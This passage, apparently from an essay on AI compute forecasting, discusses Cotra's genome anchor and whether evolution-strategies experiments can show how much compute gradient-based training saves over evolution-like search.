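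Cotra's genome anchor is a compromise between the two. As Epoch AI explains, it assumes a training process structured like evolution, in which the model has as many parameters as the genome has bytes and it takes years to see whether a change helped. But the search uses gradients instead of selection. Largely for that reason, the median is 10³³ FLOP, a hundred-millionth of the evolution anchor. Experiments with ES can't confirm a factor of a hundred million. Gradients saved no compute in some of the fine-tuning comparisons and a factor of thousands in the small pre-training run, and the saving for a large model trained from scratch could be much greater than a hundred million.
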